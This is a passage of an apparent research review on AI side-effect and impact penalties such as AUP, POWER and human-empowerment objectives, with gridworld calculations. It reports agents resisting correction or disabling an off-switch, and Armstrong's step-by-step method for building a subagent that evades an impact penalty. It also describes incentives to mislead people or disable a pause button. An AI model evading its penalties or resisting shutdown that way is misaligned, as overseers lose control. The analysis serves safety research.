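Turner, Smith and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ for rewards between 0 and 1. This bound is 0.1 here, and each step along the detour changes POWER by much less than that. Breaking the vase lowers POWER by 0.56. But these changes depend on the distribution over rewards. If the reward were certain to be the one for Left-broken, both broken states would have a POWER of 1 and Left would have a POWER of 0.9.

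### Reward before the correction and ability after it

Suppose the human speaks at time $t$. Until then, the assistant follows some policy $\pi$ and collects the true reward without knowing what it is. From then on, it collects the attainable value of the state it has reached. Its total is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i R(s_i) + \gamma^t\, V^*_R(s_t)$$

The assistant can't make $\pi$ depend on the true reward, so averaging over $\mathcal{D}$ replaces each $R(s_i)$ in the sum with the average reward $\bar{R}(s_i)$. The definition of POWER, rearranged, gives the average of the last term:

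$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[V^*_R(s_t)\bigr] = \bar{R}(s_t) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t,\gamma)$$

Putting this in, multiplying by $1-\gamma$ and averaging over correction times and the states that $\pi$ visits gives the paper's Theorem 2.7. The assistant should choose $\pi$ to maximise

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i \bar{R}(s_i)\Bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t,\gamma)\bigr]$$

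The first part is the reward the assistant collects on average up to the correction, and the second is its ability to do whatever the human then asks. With the five equally likely rewards and a correction at step 2, a robot that stays in Left scores $0.054 + 0.729 \times 0.96 = 0.75$, while one that breaks the vase immediately and stays at the right door scores $0.054 + 0.729 \times 0.40 = 0.35$.

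The first part is the same for both because the average reward is 0.2 in every state. Whenever the average reward is constant, only POWER matters, so the best policy in this example is to stand at the left door until the human speaks. To give the robot a reason to cross the room, the designer has to make some rewards more likely than others. The average reward plays the same role here as the task reward does in AUP.

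As the human's expected delay grows, the second part shrinks towards 0, and the assistant can do no better than maximise the average reward. Keeping options open is worthwhile only if the assistant will learn in time how to use them.

### A fixed chance of correction at each step

The game is a partially observable MDP, since the assistant can't see the reward. Such problems are very hard to solve in general, and the best action may depend on the whole history. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli show that the game is much easier to solve if the human has the same probability $p$ of speaking at every step from step 1 onwards. This is also a natural assumption for a designer who knows only the average waiting time, because it adds the least information. If the average is 50 steps, $p$ is 0.02.

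At each step before the correction, the assistant either carries on for another step, with probability $1-p$, or learns the true reward and gets its attainable value, with probability $p$. Theorem 2.9 combines the two in one reward function:

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[V^*_R(s)\bigr]$$

Any policy that is optimal for $R'$ at the discount rate $(1-p)\gamma$ is also an optimal way to act before the correction. The assistant can find such a policy by solving an ordinary MDP, and the policy needs no memory of earlier steps.

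For an example in which the two parts pull in different directions, let the true reward be equally likely to pay 1 per step in Right or in Right-broken, and start the robot in Left. If it breaks the vase and stays, it has an even chance of earning 9 and otherwise earns nothing, because no correction can mend the vase. That is 4.5 at any $p$. On the detour, it can still go back and break the vase if the designer turns out to want the pieces. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected totals of the true reward are:

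| Chance of correction per step | Average time to correction | Break the vase | Take the detour | Wait at the left door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 4.5 | 4.35 | 0.71 |
| 0.0154 | 65 steps | 4.5 | 4.50 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 4.5 | 5.81 | 4.05 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 4.5 | 7.21 | 7.00 |

The robot should break the vase if $p$ is below about 0.0154 and take the detour if $p$ is higher. The detour is therefore better when the expected time until a correction is less than about 65 steps.

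The robot discounts a reward 65 steps away to about a thousandth of its value, so most of the detour's benefit comes from the small chance that the designer speaks much earlier. If the robot knew exactly when the designer would speak, the detour would be better only up to step 19. The discount rate matters even more. At $\gamma = 0.99$, arriving a step late loses so little reward that the detour is better for any $p$ above about 0.0001, or one correction in roughly 9,600 steps.

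Even in this favourable model, a robot that acts perfectly sometimes breaks the vase. If $p$ is 0.01 and the designer wanted the vase whole, the robot gets no true reward. The theorem is about maximising an average over possible true rewards, and it guarantees nothing about the actual one.

### From the game to a penalty

AUP subtracts a penalty from a task reward, and one can rewrite the solution of the game in a similar form. Let $\pi^{\varnothing}$ be any baseline policy, such as doing nothing from the start, and let $s_i^{\varnothing}$ be the state it reaches after $i$ steps. For a constant $p$, the assistant acts optimally before the correction if it maximises

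$$\bar{R}(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}\bigl[V^*_R(s_i^{\varnothing})\bigr] - V^*_R(s_i)\Bigr]$$

at the discount rate $(1-p)\gamma$.

Overman and Bayati list the lack of a principled way to choose $\lambda$ and the lack of formal guarantees among AUP's main limitations. Here, $\lambda$ is replaced by $p/(1-p)$, the odds of a correction at each step, which are about 0.11 for $p = 0.1$ and 0.01 for $p = 0.01$. The odds go to 0 as $p$ goes to 0, so the less likely a correction is, the less the agent should give up to remain correctable, as the vase example also shows. Turner's dissertation mistakenly states that the odds go to infinity as $p$ goes to 0, and infers that AUP should become more conservative when correction will come later.

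The baseline in this formula has no effect on behaviour, so the formula is less like an impact penalty than it seems. The agent can't influence what would have happened under $\pi^{\varnothing}$, so subtracting that value changes every policy's score by the same amount. A baseline that breaks the vase at once would lead to the same behaviour. Baselines matter in relative reachability and AUP because those measures, unlike the game, ignore gains or take absolute values.

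Whether gains count for or against an action can reverse a decision. For the robot that has one chance to glue the vase back together, mending raises the average Q-value over the five state-indicator rewards by 3.95. In the game, this gain counts in favour of mending, while AUP penalises it by 5.80.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge that they have not derived any existing penalty as a solution of the game, and they regard choosing a baseline and deciding how to count gains as more of an art than a science. They think existing methods produce policies that do reasonably well in the game without being very sensitive to $\mathcal{D}$, but they leave the proof to future work. The theorems therefore support the general idea of staying able to pursue other rewards, but they don't justify AUP's particular way of measuring that ability.

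### Grading AUP on a thousand rewards

The game can be used to grade any agent, including one that wasn't designed to solve it. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli let an agent act for ten steps and then imagine that the designer corrects it. For a given true reward, the agent's score is the reward it has earned by then plus the discounted attainable value of the state it has reached.

They compared AUP with an agent that considers only the task reward, in the Options and Damage gridworlds from the first AUP experiments, with the crate and the pacing person. The AUP agent used 20 random auxiliary rewards, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.996$. Neither agent saw the rewards used for grading. The table gives AUP's score minus the plain agent's:

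| True reward | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random rewards: share on which AUP scored higher | 78% (780) | 49% (493) |
| 1,000 random rewards: mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random rewards: median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| 1 for the goal, −2 for the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The same reward with its signs reversed | −2 | −20 |

The last two rows show the benefit of keeping an option open. When the side effect was bad, AUP gained almost 500, about the discounted total of a penalty of 2 on every step forever. When the side effect was desirable, AUP lost very little because it had only delayed the side effect and could still cause it after the correction. But this pair of rewards is an easy test, and the researchers note that AUP was designed to pass these cases.

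The random rewards are a broader test but not an independent one, because the researchers drew them in the same way as AUP's auxiliary rewards. Even so, AUP's advantage in Options was small on a scale where values can reach 250, and in Damage it did better only about half the time. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli say they are unsure why the results for Damage differ.

One possible reason is that, under random rewards, losing a large part of the environment barely reduces the reward the robot can get. In the earlier room with 20 positions and one vase, breaking the vase reduces the number of reachable states from 40 to 20. If every state gets a random reward between 0 and 1, the highest of 40 rewards averages 0.976 and the highest of 20 averages 0.952. Ignoring travel time, the robot loses about 6 out of 250, because it can nearly always find a high-reward state after the vase breaks. A designer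 who cares about the vase would lose far more, so an average over random rewards can make serious damage look minor.

In an appendix, the researchers removed the absolute value from the AUP penalty and got exactly the same behaviour before the correction. This is puzzling because the modified formula, as printed, rewards the agent for lowering its attainable values. In the vase world, the robot would break the vase at every value of $\lambda$. Either the printed formula has the wrong sign or the penalty's direction didn't matter in these two gridworlds, in which case they provide little evidence about which penalty is right.

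### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues had already started from a similar idea in their 2020 paper on future tasks. They argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same environment. For example, if the robot breaks the vase, it can't put flowers in it later.

In their model, an unknown second task begins where the current one stops. It asks the agent to reach one particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. The agent's ability to do task $i$ from state $s$ is the expected value of $\gamma^{N_i(s)}$, where $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps to the goal. On each step of the current task, the agent receives an extra reward of

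$$\beta\,(1-\gamma)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\bigr]$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$ and $\beta$ is the importance of future tasks. The factor $1-\gamma$ is there because the method treats the discount rate as the chance that the current task continues for another step. When the task ends, the factor becomes 1.

Suppose the robot in the vase world earns a reward of 1 for reaching the right door, where its current task ends. Its total is $0.9 + 0.43\beta$ if it goes through the vase, $0.81 + 0.83\beta$ if it takes the detour, and $0.884\beta$ if it stays at the left door forever. The robot therefore takes the detour if $\beta$ is between about 0.23 and 15.

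Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest $\beta$ at which the agent still completes its current task. A designer can apply this rule without knowing which side effects are bad, whereas the search in Krakovna and colleagues' earlier study used a hidden measure of good behaviour. The rule requires testing the agent somewhere it can safely fail.

In one gridworld, a vase stood on the shortest path to the goal. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state avoided breaking it, and so did the future-task agent. The two agents behaved differently in puzzles where the agent collects coins and may push boxes into places from which it can't recover them. Collecting a coin makes the starting state unreachable, so the reversibility reward no longer discouraged irreversible pushes. The agent with that reward caused as many side effects as an agent with no extra reward: two per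 episode with two boxes and three with three. The future-task agent caused none with two boxes when it stored its values exactly, but this exact method ran out of memory with three. When it used a small neural network instead, the agent caused 0.53 side effects per episode with two boxes and broke the single vase in 12% of episodes.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli describe this method as approximately a special case of Theorem 2.9, with $\mathcal{D}$ uniform over the state-indicator rewards. Setting $p = 1-\gamma$ gives the second term of $R'$ the same form as the extra reward with $\beta = 1$. The match is inexact because a future task gives its reward once, when the agent reaches the goal, and the agent knows its current task instead of averaging over possible ones. The theorem would also discount the time before the correction by $\gamma^2$ instead of $\gamma$.

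The resemblance extends to a fault. Without a baseline, the future-task agent took the sushi away from the person who was about to eat it, and an agent that solves the delayed specification game can have the same incentive. Let $F_0$ be the probability that the true reward pays for the dish being on the belt, and $F_1$ the probability that it pays for the dish having been eaten. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent prevents the meal until it hears from the human if

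$$(1+9p)\,F_0 > F_1$$

If the two are equally likely, it does so for any chance of correction above 0. This is the right decision for an agent that has no idea whether people would rather eat the sushi or look at it, so the mistake is in the distribution.

Krakovna and colleagues correct for this by adding a reference agent that has followed a baseline policy so far and then attempts the same future task. The real agent gets credit only once both have reached the goal, so it gains nothing by preserving a dish that would have been lost anyway. They prove that in deterministic environments this removes the incentive to interfere. Removing it is harder when events are random. If a visitor knocks over the vase on 10% of visits, the agent should leave those accidents alone and still not break the vase on the other 90%. It would have to know in advance whether the visitor was going to knock over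 the vase, and Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to arrange that outside a simulation.

### If the correction depends on what the agent does

The theorems assume that the correction arrives at its random time regardless of what the agent has done. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli themselves doubt this, because an agent might move too far away for people to reach it, or might prevent the correction to keep pursuing its current objective.

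An agent solving the game would have no reason to prevent correction. Learning the true reward can only raise its expected total, so it does best if corrected as early as possible. But an agent trained on a fixed task reward with an impact penalty isn't uncertain about its reward, so a correction would replace the objective it is maximising with another one. Using the game to justify such an agent means assuming that it won't resist correction, which its training may not ensure.

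The robot's distance from the designer can by itself change which choice is best. In the example with the two possible rewards, suppose the designer can reach the robot only at the left door, with a 10% chance per step. Applying Theorem 2.9 as if the correction could arrive anywhere makes the detour look best, with a value of 5.81. But the robot would stay at the right door forever and never hear from the designer, so the detour would actually be worth 4.05. Waiting at the left door for the correction is also worth 4.05, so breaking the vase, worth 4.5, is now the best choice.

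The same thing happens if the designer speaks only after noticing damage, which is how people often discover a bad specification. A robot that keeps the vase whole would then never use the options it had preserved.

The assumption can also be too pessimistic. A designer who sees the robot heading for the vase may shout before it gets there. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a broader class of games in which the human's best strategy depends on the state and the robot's current beliefs, and the robot learns from how the human acts. A robot in such a game may learn what the designer wants long before anyone states it in full. The delayed game leaves out this early learning, and with it many of the ways people ordinarily prevent accidents.

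It also assumes that the true reward stays the same while the agent acts. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows preferences to change, but only in a sequence fixed before play begins. It proves fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance if preferences can adapt during the game. This matters for side effects because people get used to them. A designer who has lived with the broken vase for a month may no longer ask for a whole one, and a score based on the later preference would not count the loss.

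### If the distribution is wrong

The assistant also has to know $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose that in the example the chance of correction is still 10% per step, but the two rewards have different probabilities. The robot then takes the detour as long as it assigns the reward for Right a probability of at least about 40%. If the designer wants the vase whole but has supplied a distribution that assigns that reward only 30%, the robot goes straight through the vase, which is the correct solution to the game for that distribution.

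A uniform distribution has the same weakness as equal weights in relative reachability. In the version of the vase world with $N$ broken states, Right-broken has more POWER than Left once $N$ is above 30. An agent that seeks POWER would then have a reason to break the vase.

Real distributions would also cover far more than the two rewards in this example. According to *AssistanceZero*, earlier experiments with assistance games used around ten possible reward parameters or fewer, while its environment has about $10^{400}$. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge that the designer's uncertainty is hard to specify in practice. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback, which again means learning human preferences.

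### A guarantee for every reward

One result needs no distribution over rewards. The bound that keeps AUP's penalty small for reversible steps holds for every reward between 0 and 1, including the true one. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli point out that it limits what an agent can lose while it can still return to its starting state. If the agent can certainly get back in $k$ steps, its attainable value for the true reward is at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$ lower than at the start. The robot needs two steps to return from Right to Left, so the bound is 1.9. A designer who wants the robot at the left door loses exactly that much, since the attainable value falls from 10 to 8.1.

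The guarantee weakens as the return trip gets longer. At $\gamma = 0.996$, a return trip of 20 steps limits the loss to about 19 out of 250, but at $\gamma = 0.99$, a trip of 100 steps allows a loss of 63 out of 100. The bound also covers only the reward the agent could still earn. If the designer wants the robot at the left door but it stays at the right door, its attainable value never drops below 8.1, yet it collects only the reward of 1 from its first step unless someone corrects it.

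The larger difficulty is that agents often can't keep the starting state reachable, as Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli note. A robot that makes an omelette can't return to a kitchen with whole eggs, so once it breaks an egg, the bound gives no guarantee about the rest of the kitchen.

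## Whose abilities the measure counts

When a flood covers a forest, survival there becomes harder for deer and easier for fish. Turner uses this example to argue that one event can have different impacts on different agents, depending on their abilities, goals, location and knowledge. Similarly, a hill full of ore is of little use to settlers who lack the equipment to mine it.

An attainable value therefore needs a label for the agent as well as for the reward:

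$$V^{i}_R(s) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_i} V^{\pi}_R(s)$$

Here $\Pi_i$ is the set of policies that agent $i$ can follow. A fish in the flooded forest can follow policies that a deer can't. Relative reachability and AUP both use the policies of the acting agent.

Turner regards this dependence on the agent as an advantage. Suppose one action rotates a distant shell of the universe that nobody can reach, and another ruins the Earth, sparing only what one person needs to survive. Relative reachability gives the rotation the maximum penalty, because every state with the old arrangement is now out of reach. That person's attainable values hardly change with the rotation but fall steeply when the Earth is ruined, which matches how most people would judge the two actions. However, the example works because the attainable values belong to a human. Both penalties might be near zero for a robot whose auxiliary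 rewards depended only on its charging station.

### From the agent's abilities to other people's

In an interview on AXRP (2021), Filan puts this objection to Turner. A broken vase seems bad because its owner can no longer display it, not because the robot can't. Turner replies that the robot's abilities are easier to specify, since the designer already knows what actions it has, and that he doesn't know how to deal with the problems of quantifying a human's actions. He also gives an argument for why the robot's abilities might be enough:

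1. The robot stays able to earn the true reward.
2. People stay able to correct the robot, so they can have it pursue that reward.
3. What the robot earns for the true reward is as good for people as what they would have earned themselves.
4. People can therefore still get at least what the robot could earn for them.

Turner admits that the robot's value doesn't always measure a person's. For example, a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner, which doesn't help the owner.

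The argument also covers only people who can direct the robot. Anyone else has to rely on their own abilities, so the measure protects them only if actions that reduce their abilities also reduce what the robot could do for people. This premise is weak. In his dissertation, Turner describes a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room. If the robot has a thin arm and can fetch the card in a few steps, its attainable values barely change, even if the owner can't get the card out.

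The premise fails completely in a small example with two people. The agent and Ana are in one room, Ben is in the next, and the door between them is open. The agent can lock the door and keep the only key. Walking through takes one step, unlocking takes another, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Each candidate reward gives 1 for every step that the agent or person in question spends in a given room.

| Whose attainable value | Near room, door open | Near room, door locked | Far room, door open | Far room, door locked |
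|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Ana | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The average AUP penalty for locking the door is about 0.4 when the auxiliary set consists of the agent's two rewards. The same formula gives about 4 when applied to Ana's values or to Ben's. If the agent could unlock the door while walking through it, its penalty would be 0.

Adding auxiliary rewards about Ana helps less than one might expect. Suppose one of these rewards is for Ana being in the far room, and she walks through whenever the door is open. While she is in the near room, the agent's attainable value for this reward is 9 with the door open and still 8.1 with it locked, because the calculation assumes that the agent would unlock the door for her. The penalty doesn't make it do so. If Ana wants to enter the far room and Ben wants her kept out, the agent can still satisfy either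 of them, but the agent now decides whether she enters, instead of Ana and Ben.

### Retained ability and gained power

The key lets the agent help Ana, and also gives the agent power over her. Under Turner's argument in the interview, the agent's ability to open the door counts as protection for Ana. A measure that penalises only losses will therefore never penalise an agent for collecting keys. But if it also penalises gains, the agent has a reason to refuse a key that somebody hands it for a good purpose.

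In his later posts, Turner puts more weight on preventing the agent from gaining power. He conjectures that goals at odds with human interests tend to lead to catastrophe because pursuing them gives an agent reasons to seek power. If this is right, an agent with no incentive to gain power will leave people's attainable values largely intact, even if it knows nothing about them. The conjecture replaces the weak premise about matching abilities with a claim about why agents harm people.

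At first, a reward for staying switched on looked to Turner like a good proxy for power. But an agent might greatly increase its ability to do its own task without increasing its measured ability to survive. For example, it could build a machine that watches it and holds its survival value at the old level if it ever starts to maximise survival. In 2020, Turner therefore proposed penalising gains in the agent's ability to earn its own task reward $R$. The agent can't hide such a gain from the penalty and still benefit from it. His final version of the penalty is

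$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}[V^*_R(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s''\sim T(s,\varnothing)}[V^*_R(s'')],\; 0\bigr)}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

The numerator is how much more task reward the agent could earn after action $a$ than after doing nothing. It leaves out the reward for the current step, so the agent can collect reward freely as long as it doesn't become better placed to collect more. The denominator is what the agent loses by waiting one step. Turner included it because a very capable agent's attainable value may be close to its maximum, so even a dangerous gain looks small in absolute terms. If doing nothing is optimal, the denominator is 0 and the agent does nothing.

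In the gridworld where the agent can disable its off-switch, Turner found that this version resisted correction only when $\lambda$ was at most 0.125, whereas the model-free AUP agent resisted it for any $\lambda$ up to 1.

The new penalty protects the vase no better than AUP with the task reward as its only auxiliary reward, since the detour's value is still exactly 90% of the value of breaking the vase at every $\lambda$. It also doesn't protect Ana. If the agent's task is to dust the near room, locking the door leaves its ability to dust unchanged and so incurs no penalty. The agent may therefore imprison her if a closed door keeps out even a little dust.

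A critic in the forum discussion doubts that any setting of such a penalty is both safe and useful. He expects that a strong penalty would block most interesting plans, and that one weak enough to allow them would also allow catastrophic plans. Turner partly agrees. He notes that AUP hinders well-intentioned agents as much as bad ones and wouldn't let an agent gain the power it needed to stop other dangerous AI systems. By the time of the AXRP interview, he had also become less hopeful because, even if designers could reliably limit an AI's impact, competing firms would each be tempted to raise the limit a little.

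### Building a helper that the penalty doesn't see

Stuart Armstrong raises a different objection in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, a forum post from 2020. The penalty depends on what the agent itself could do, so the agent can build a second agent, called a subagent, to do what the penalty discourages.

Armstrong's gridworld has a blue button, which gives the task reward, and a red button, which gives the only auxiliary reward. Either robot can press them. With the stepwise baseline, the agent avoids the penalty as follows:

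1. It assembles the subagent from parts lying nearby. Throughout, its quickest way to the red button is to walk there, so its attainable value is the same as if it had paused.
2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then to act as it pleases.
3. It switches the subagent on. The agent could still walk to the red button without interference, so its attainable value still hasn't changed.
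4. It does nothing from then on. The penalty for doing nothing is always 0, whatever the subagent does.

To extend this to other situations, the agent programs the subagent to help or hinder it if it starts to maximise an auxiliary reward, just enough to keep the attainable value at its old level. The agent never does this, so the subagent remains free to act as it otherwise would.

The vase world shows how much the agent can save. Suppose a helper stands ready at the left door. If the robot switches it on and then stays put for one step, the helper breaks the vase. If the robot moves instead, the helper shuts down for good. Switching it on changes only two of the robot's five attainable values, each by 0.9. The reward for Left falls from 10 to 9.1, since the robot would have to step to Detour and back to save the vase, and the reward for Left-broken rises from 8.1 to 9. The average penalty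 is 0.32. The robot then stands still, which costs nothing, and crosses the room after the vase has broken. With the task reward at the right door, its options are

$$\text{break the vase: } 9 - 5.22\lambda \qquad \text{detour: } 8.1 - 1.55\lambda \qquad \text{use the helper: } 7.29 - 0.62\lambda$$

The helper is the best option when $\lambda$ is between about 0.87 and 11.8. This range includes most of the values at which the robot would otherwise have taken the detour, so a designer who raised $\lambda$ to be careful would end up with a broken vase.

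An inaction rollout easily detects this helper. It predicts that the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so it penalises the robot for switching the helper on. This works only if the rollout uses inaction or the agent's actual policy. With another default, such as a simple program that keeps a car in its lane, the subagent can behave well while the agent follows that program and act freely once the agent stops following it.

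The never-acted baseline would also register the broken vase, because the robot's own attainable values for the whole-vase states would drop to 0. Armstrong concludes that, under this baseline, a subagent can't get around a penalty on losses but can mostly get around a penalty on gains. In his example, the agent starts eight steps from the red button, and moving any closer counts as a gain. To avoid the penalty, it must reach the blue button through a winding corridor, which takes 28 turns. A subagent can walk past the red button and get there in nine. At $\gamma = 0.9$, that raises the task reward from 0.05 to 0.39, before accounting for the time it takes to build the subagent. The subagent's position doesn't affect the penalty, because the agent itself is still eight steps away.

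The agent has to give up some control for this to work. If it could order the subagent onto the red button, its own attainable value would rise as the subagent approached. The subagent also can't press the red button without triggering the penalty. The penalty therefore still restricts what the subagent does, but it doesn't keep the subagent from gaining the ability to do those things, as it did with the agent, which is a serious loss for a penalty meant to limit power.

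One possible reply is to count the subagent's abilities too, but Armstrong doubts that there is a clear way to recognise subagents. For example, the agent could send a boulder rolling past the red button instead of a subagent. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it decided to turn, and a machine hardwired to go straight is hardly different. A commenter on the forum points out that if the measure no longer assumed that the agent itself does the optimising, the penalty would also apply when people became better at something. This could give the agent a reason to hold them back.

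Turner proposed using the task reward as the auxiliary reward partly in response to Armstrong. An agent that wants to do its task seems to have no reason to build a subagent that keeps its measured ability to do that task low. But Armstrong found a way around this too. The agent plans to finish the subagent in $N$ turns. If it finishes on time, the subagent holds the agent back for one turn and then pursues the task. If the agent pauses once, the subagent starts one turn late but skips the delay. The attainable task reward is then the same at every turn whether the agent builds or pauses, so the penalty is 0. Turner largely accepts Armstrong's general diagnosis that an agent can undermine AUP by restricting its own future actions, but he expects a better design to solve the problem, as happened with earlier objections.

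Nobody has shown that an agent could build such a subagent with little penalty in a realistic environment, where it would have to keep many attainable values steady at once while using up materials and time. Armstrong replies that a highly capable agent should find a way in most situations, since he found several himself and no theorem rules them out. At present, the objection matters most for the hope that AUP could restrain an agent more intelligent than its designers.

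### Adding other agents' values to the reward

If a penalty on the agent's own abilities protects other people only indirectly, a designer can instead count their values directly. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), an early attempt at this, has the agent imagine itself in another agent's place to estimate what the other will get. The agent does not have to learn anyone else's reward, but the method assumes that both want some of the same things, and it can misjudge what is good for the other where their wants differ.

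Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead give the agent a set $\mathcal{V}$ of value functions that may belong to other agents, with a probability $P(V)$ for each. The agent completes its own task first, and then the others act in whatever state it has left behind. When it reaches a final state $s'$, its reward is

$$\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V \in \mathcal{V}} P(V)\,V(s')$$

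Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward, and the "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ determine how much its own reward and the others' prospects count. On earlier steps, the agent receives only $\alpha_1 r_1$. The value functions needn't be optimal, so they can describe what people will actually manage to do rather than the best they could do.

This reward encourages the agent to help others as well as avoid harming them. To discourage only harm, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replace $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Improvements then earn nothing, although an improvement can still make up for harm the agent does to the same person. In one example, several other agents want to play with a doll. The agent moves the doll closer to most of them under the original reward, but leaves it in place under the modified reward because moving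 it would make things worse for one of them.

They also tested a version in which two agents act at the same time, and the caring agent receives a share of the other's reward at every step. Both have to build a box in a factory that opens with a single shared key. The second agent follows a fixed policy. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the results were:

| Weight on the second agent ($\alpha_2$) | Behaviour of the caring agent | Its reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
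|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| From 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the caring agent's reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 90, so any weight above 1/90 on the other's reward is enough to make returning it worthwhile. Waiting lowers the caring agent's reward by another 8 and raises the other's by 8, so it is worthwhile only if the caring agent values the other's reward more than its own. A designer therefore has a wide range of suitable weights here. Ana's locked door is similar, since opening it takes the agent a step or two and gives her access to a whole room.

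Caring about one person can harm another, though. In one example, an agent can cross someone's garden to reach the exit. With a weight of 1 on the gardener, it walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 in reward to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer route too. The weights have to express how much each person's interests matter, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. They also acknowledge that the agent may avoid finishing its task if it would be penalized for how that affects others. They haven't addressed how to obtain a realistic distribution over value functions. Counting other people's values makes the measure more relevant, but it brings back the problem of finding out what people want.

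### Measuring human power over many possible goals

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) try to avoid that problem by counting how many different goals a person could achieve, without estimating which ones the person has. The robot's only objective is to increase human power over time.

In their later, more axiomatic version, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a goal $g$ is a set of states that person $h$ might want to reach. If the current state is in $g$, the person's capability $C_h^g(s)$ is 1. If the world has ended without reaching $g$, it is 0. Otherwise it is

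$$C_h^g(s) = \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[C_h^g(s')\bigr]$$

where the expectation assumes that the person acts as someone with goal $g$ would, mistakes included, and that the robot follows its actual policy. The person's power, in bits, combines all the goals:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

With $\zeta$ at its suggested value of 2, reliable options count for more. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits.

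Suppose Ana has two possible goals, being in the near room and being in the far room, that she makes no mistakes, and that $\gamma_h$ is 0.9. With the door open, her power is $\log_2(1 + 0.81) = 0.86$ bits. If the agent locks the door and ignores her, her power falls to 0. If the agent locks the door but will open it as soon as she wants to go through, her power is 0.73 bits. AUP couldn't distinguish the last two cases, because it depends on what the agent could do, not on what it will do.

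This is circular because human power depends on the robot's policy, and the robot chooses its policy to increase human power. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham partly remove the circularity by assuming that people expect the worst from the robot unless it has committed itself. The robot then has a reason to make commitments, such as labelling a button "open the door" and opening the door when someone presses it. They can find an exact solution to the equations if no state can recur, but in other environments the solution may not be unique.

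The 2025 paper tests the idea in a gridworld much like Ana's room. A locked door blocks a person's way, and only the robot can fetch the key. The robot doesn't know where the person wants to go, so every open square counts as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn a helpful sequence of actions without knowing the person's goal. But with one person and one obstacle, opening the door was the best way to increase human power, so the experiment didn't test how the robot would handle conflicts between people or between goals.

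When applied to several people, the formula penalises inequality. With the 2025 settings, taking away one person's last choice between two options outweighs any gain to another person who already has at least that much choice. The formula also accounts for people's limited ability to choose. The robot offers a person about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options, where $\beta$ measures how reliably that person picks the best one, because a longer menu would lead to too many mistakes. With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, that is roughly 19 options.

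Heitzig and Potham themselves list some less welcome incentives. The robot might become much more powerful than the people it helps, for example by doing research that only it can understand. It might mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs helped them coordinate, and it might disable its own pause button if it considered itself very useful. They aren't sure these effects are bad, since the robot would cause them only when they increased total human power. That is reassuring only if the formula captures everything that matters about power. They also warn that errors in training could give the robot a convenient but inaccurate model of people. A robot that overestimated how well people understand their options would overestimate their power.

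Counting all goals equally also causes the same problem as counting all states equally. Suppose a person can move around the vase world exactly as the robot can, and each state is a possible goal. The person has 1.98 bits of power in Left and 0.86 in Right-broken. But if the model distinguishes enough arrangements of the broken pieces to have 16 or more broken states, breaking the vase increases the person's measured power. Heitzig and Potham recognise that single states make poor goals for this reason and prefer broader sets of states, but somebody still has to choose the sets.

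The designer must also decide whose power to include. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies an assistant that helps one user while a bystander shares the same environment. It counts the bystander as disempowered if their average empowerment over the states visited is lower under the assistant's policy than under a reference policy, which serves as the baseline. The bystander can lose empowerment even when both people follow fixed policies, because the assistant's objective doesn't include the bystander.

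### What a single-agent model leaves out

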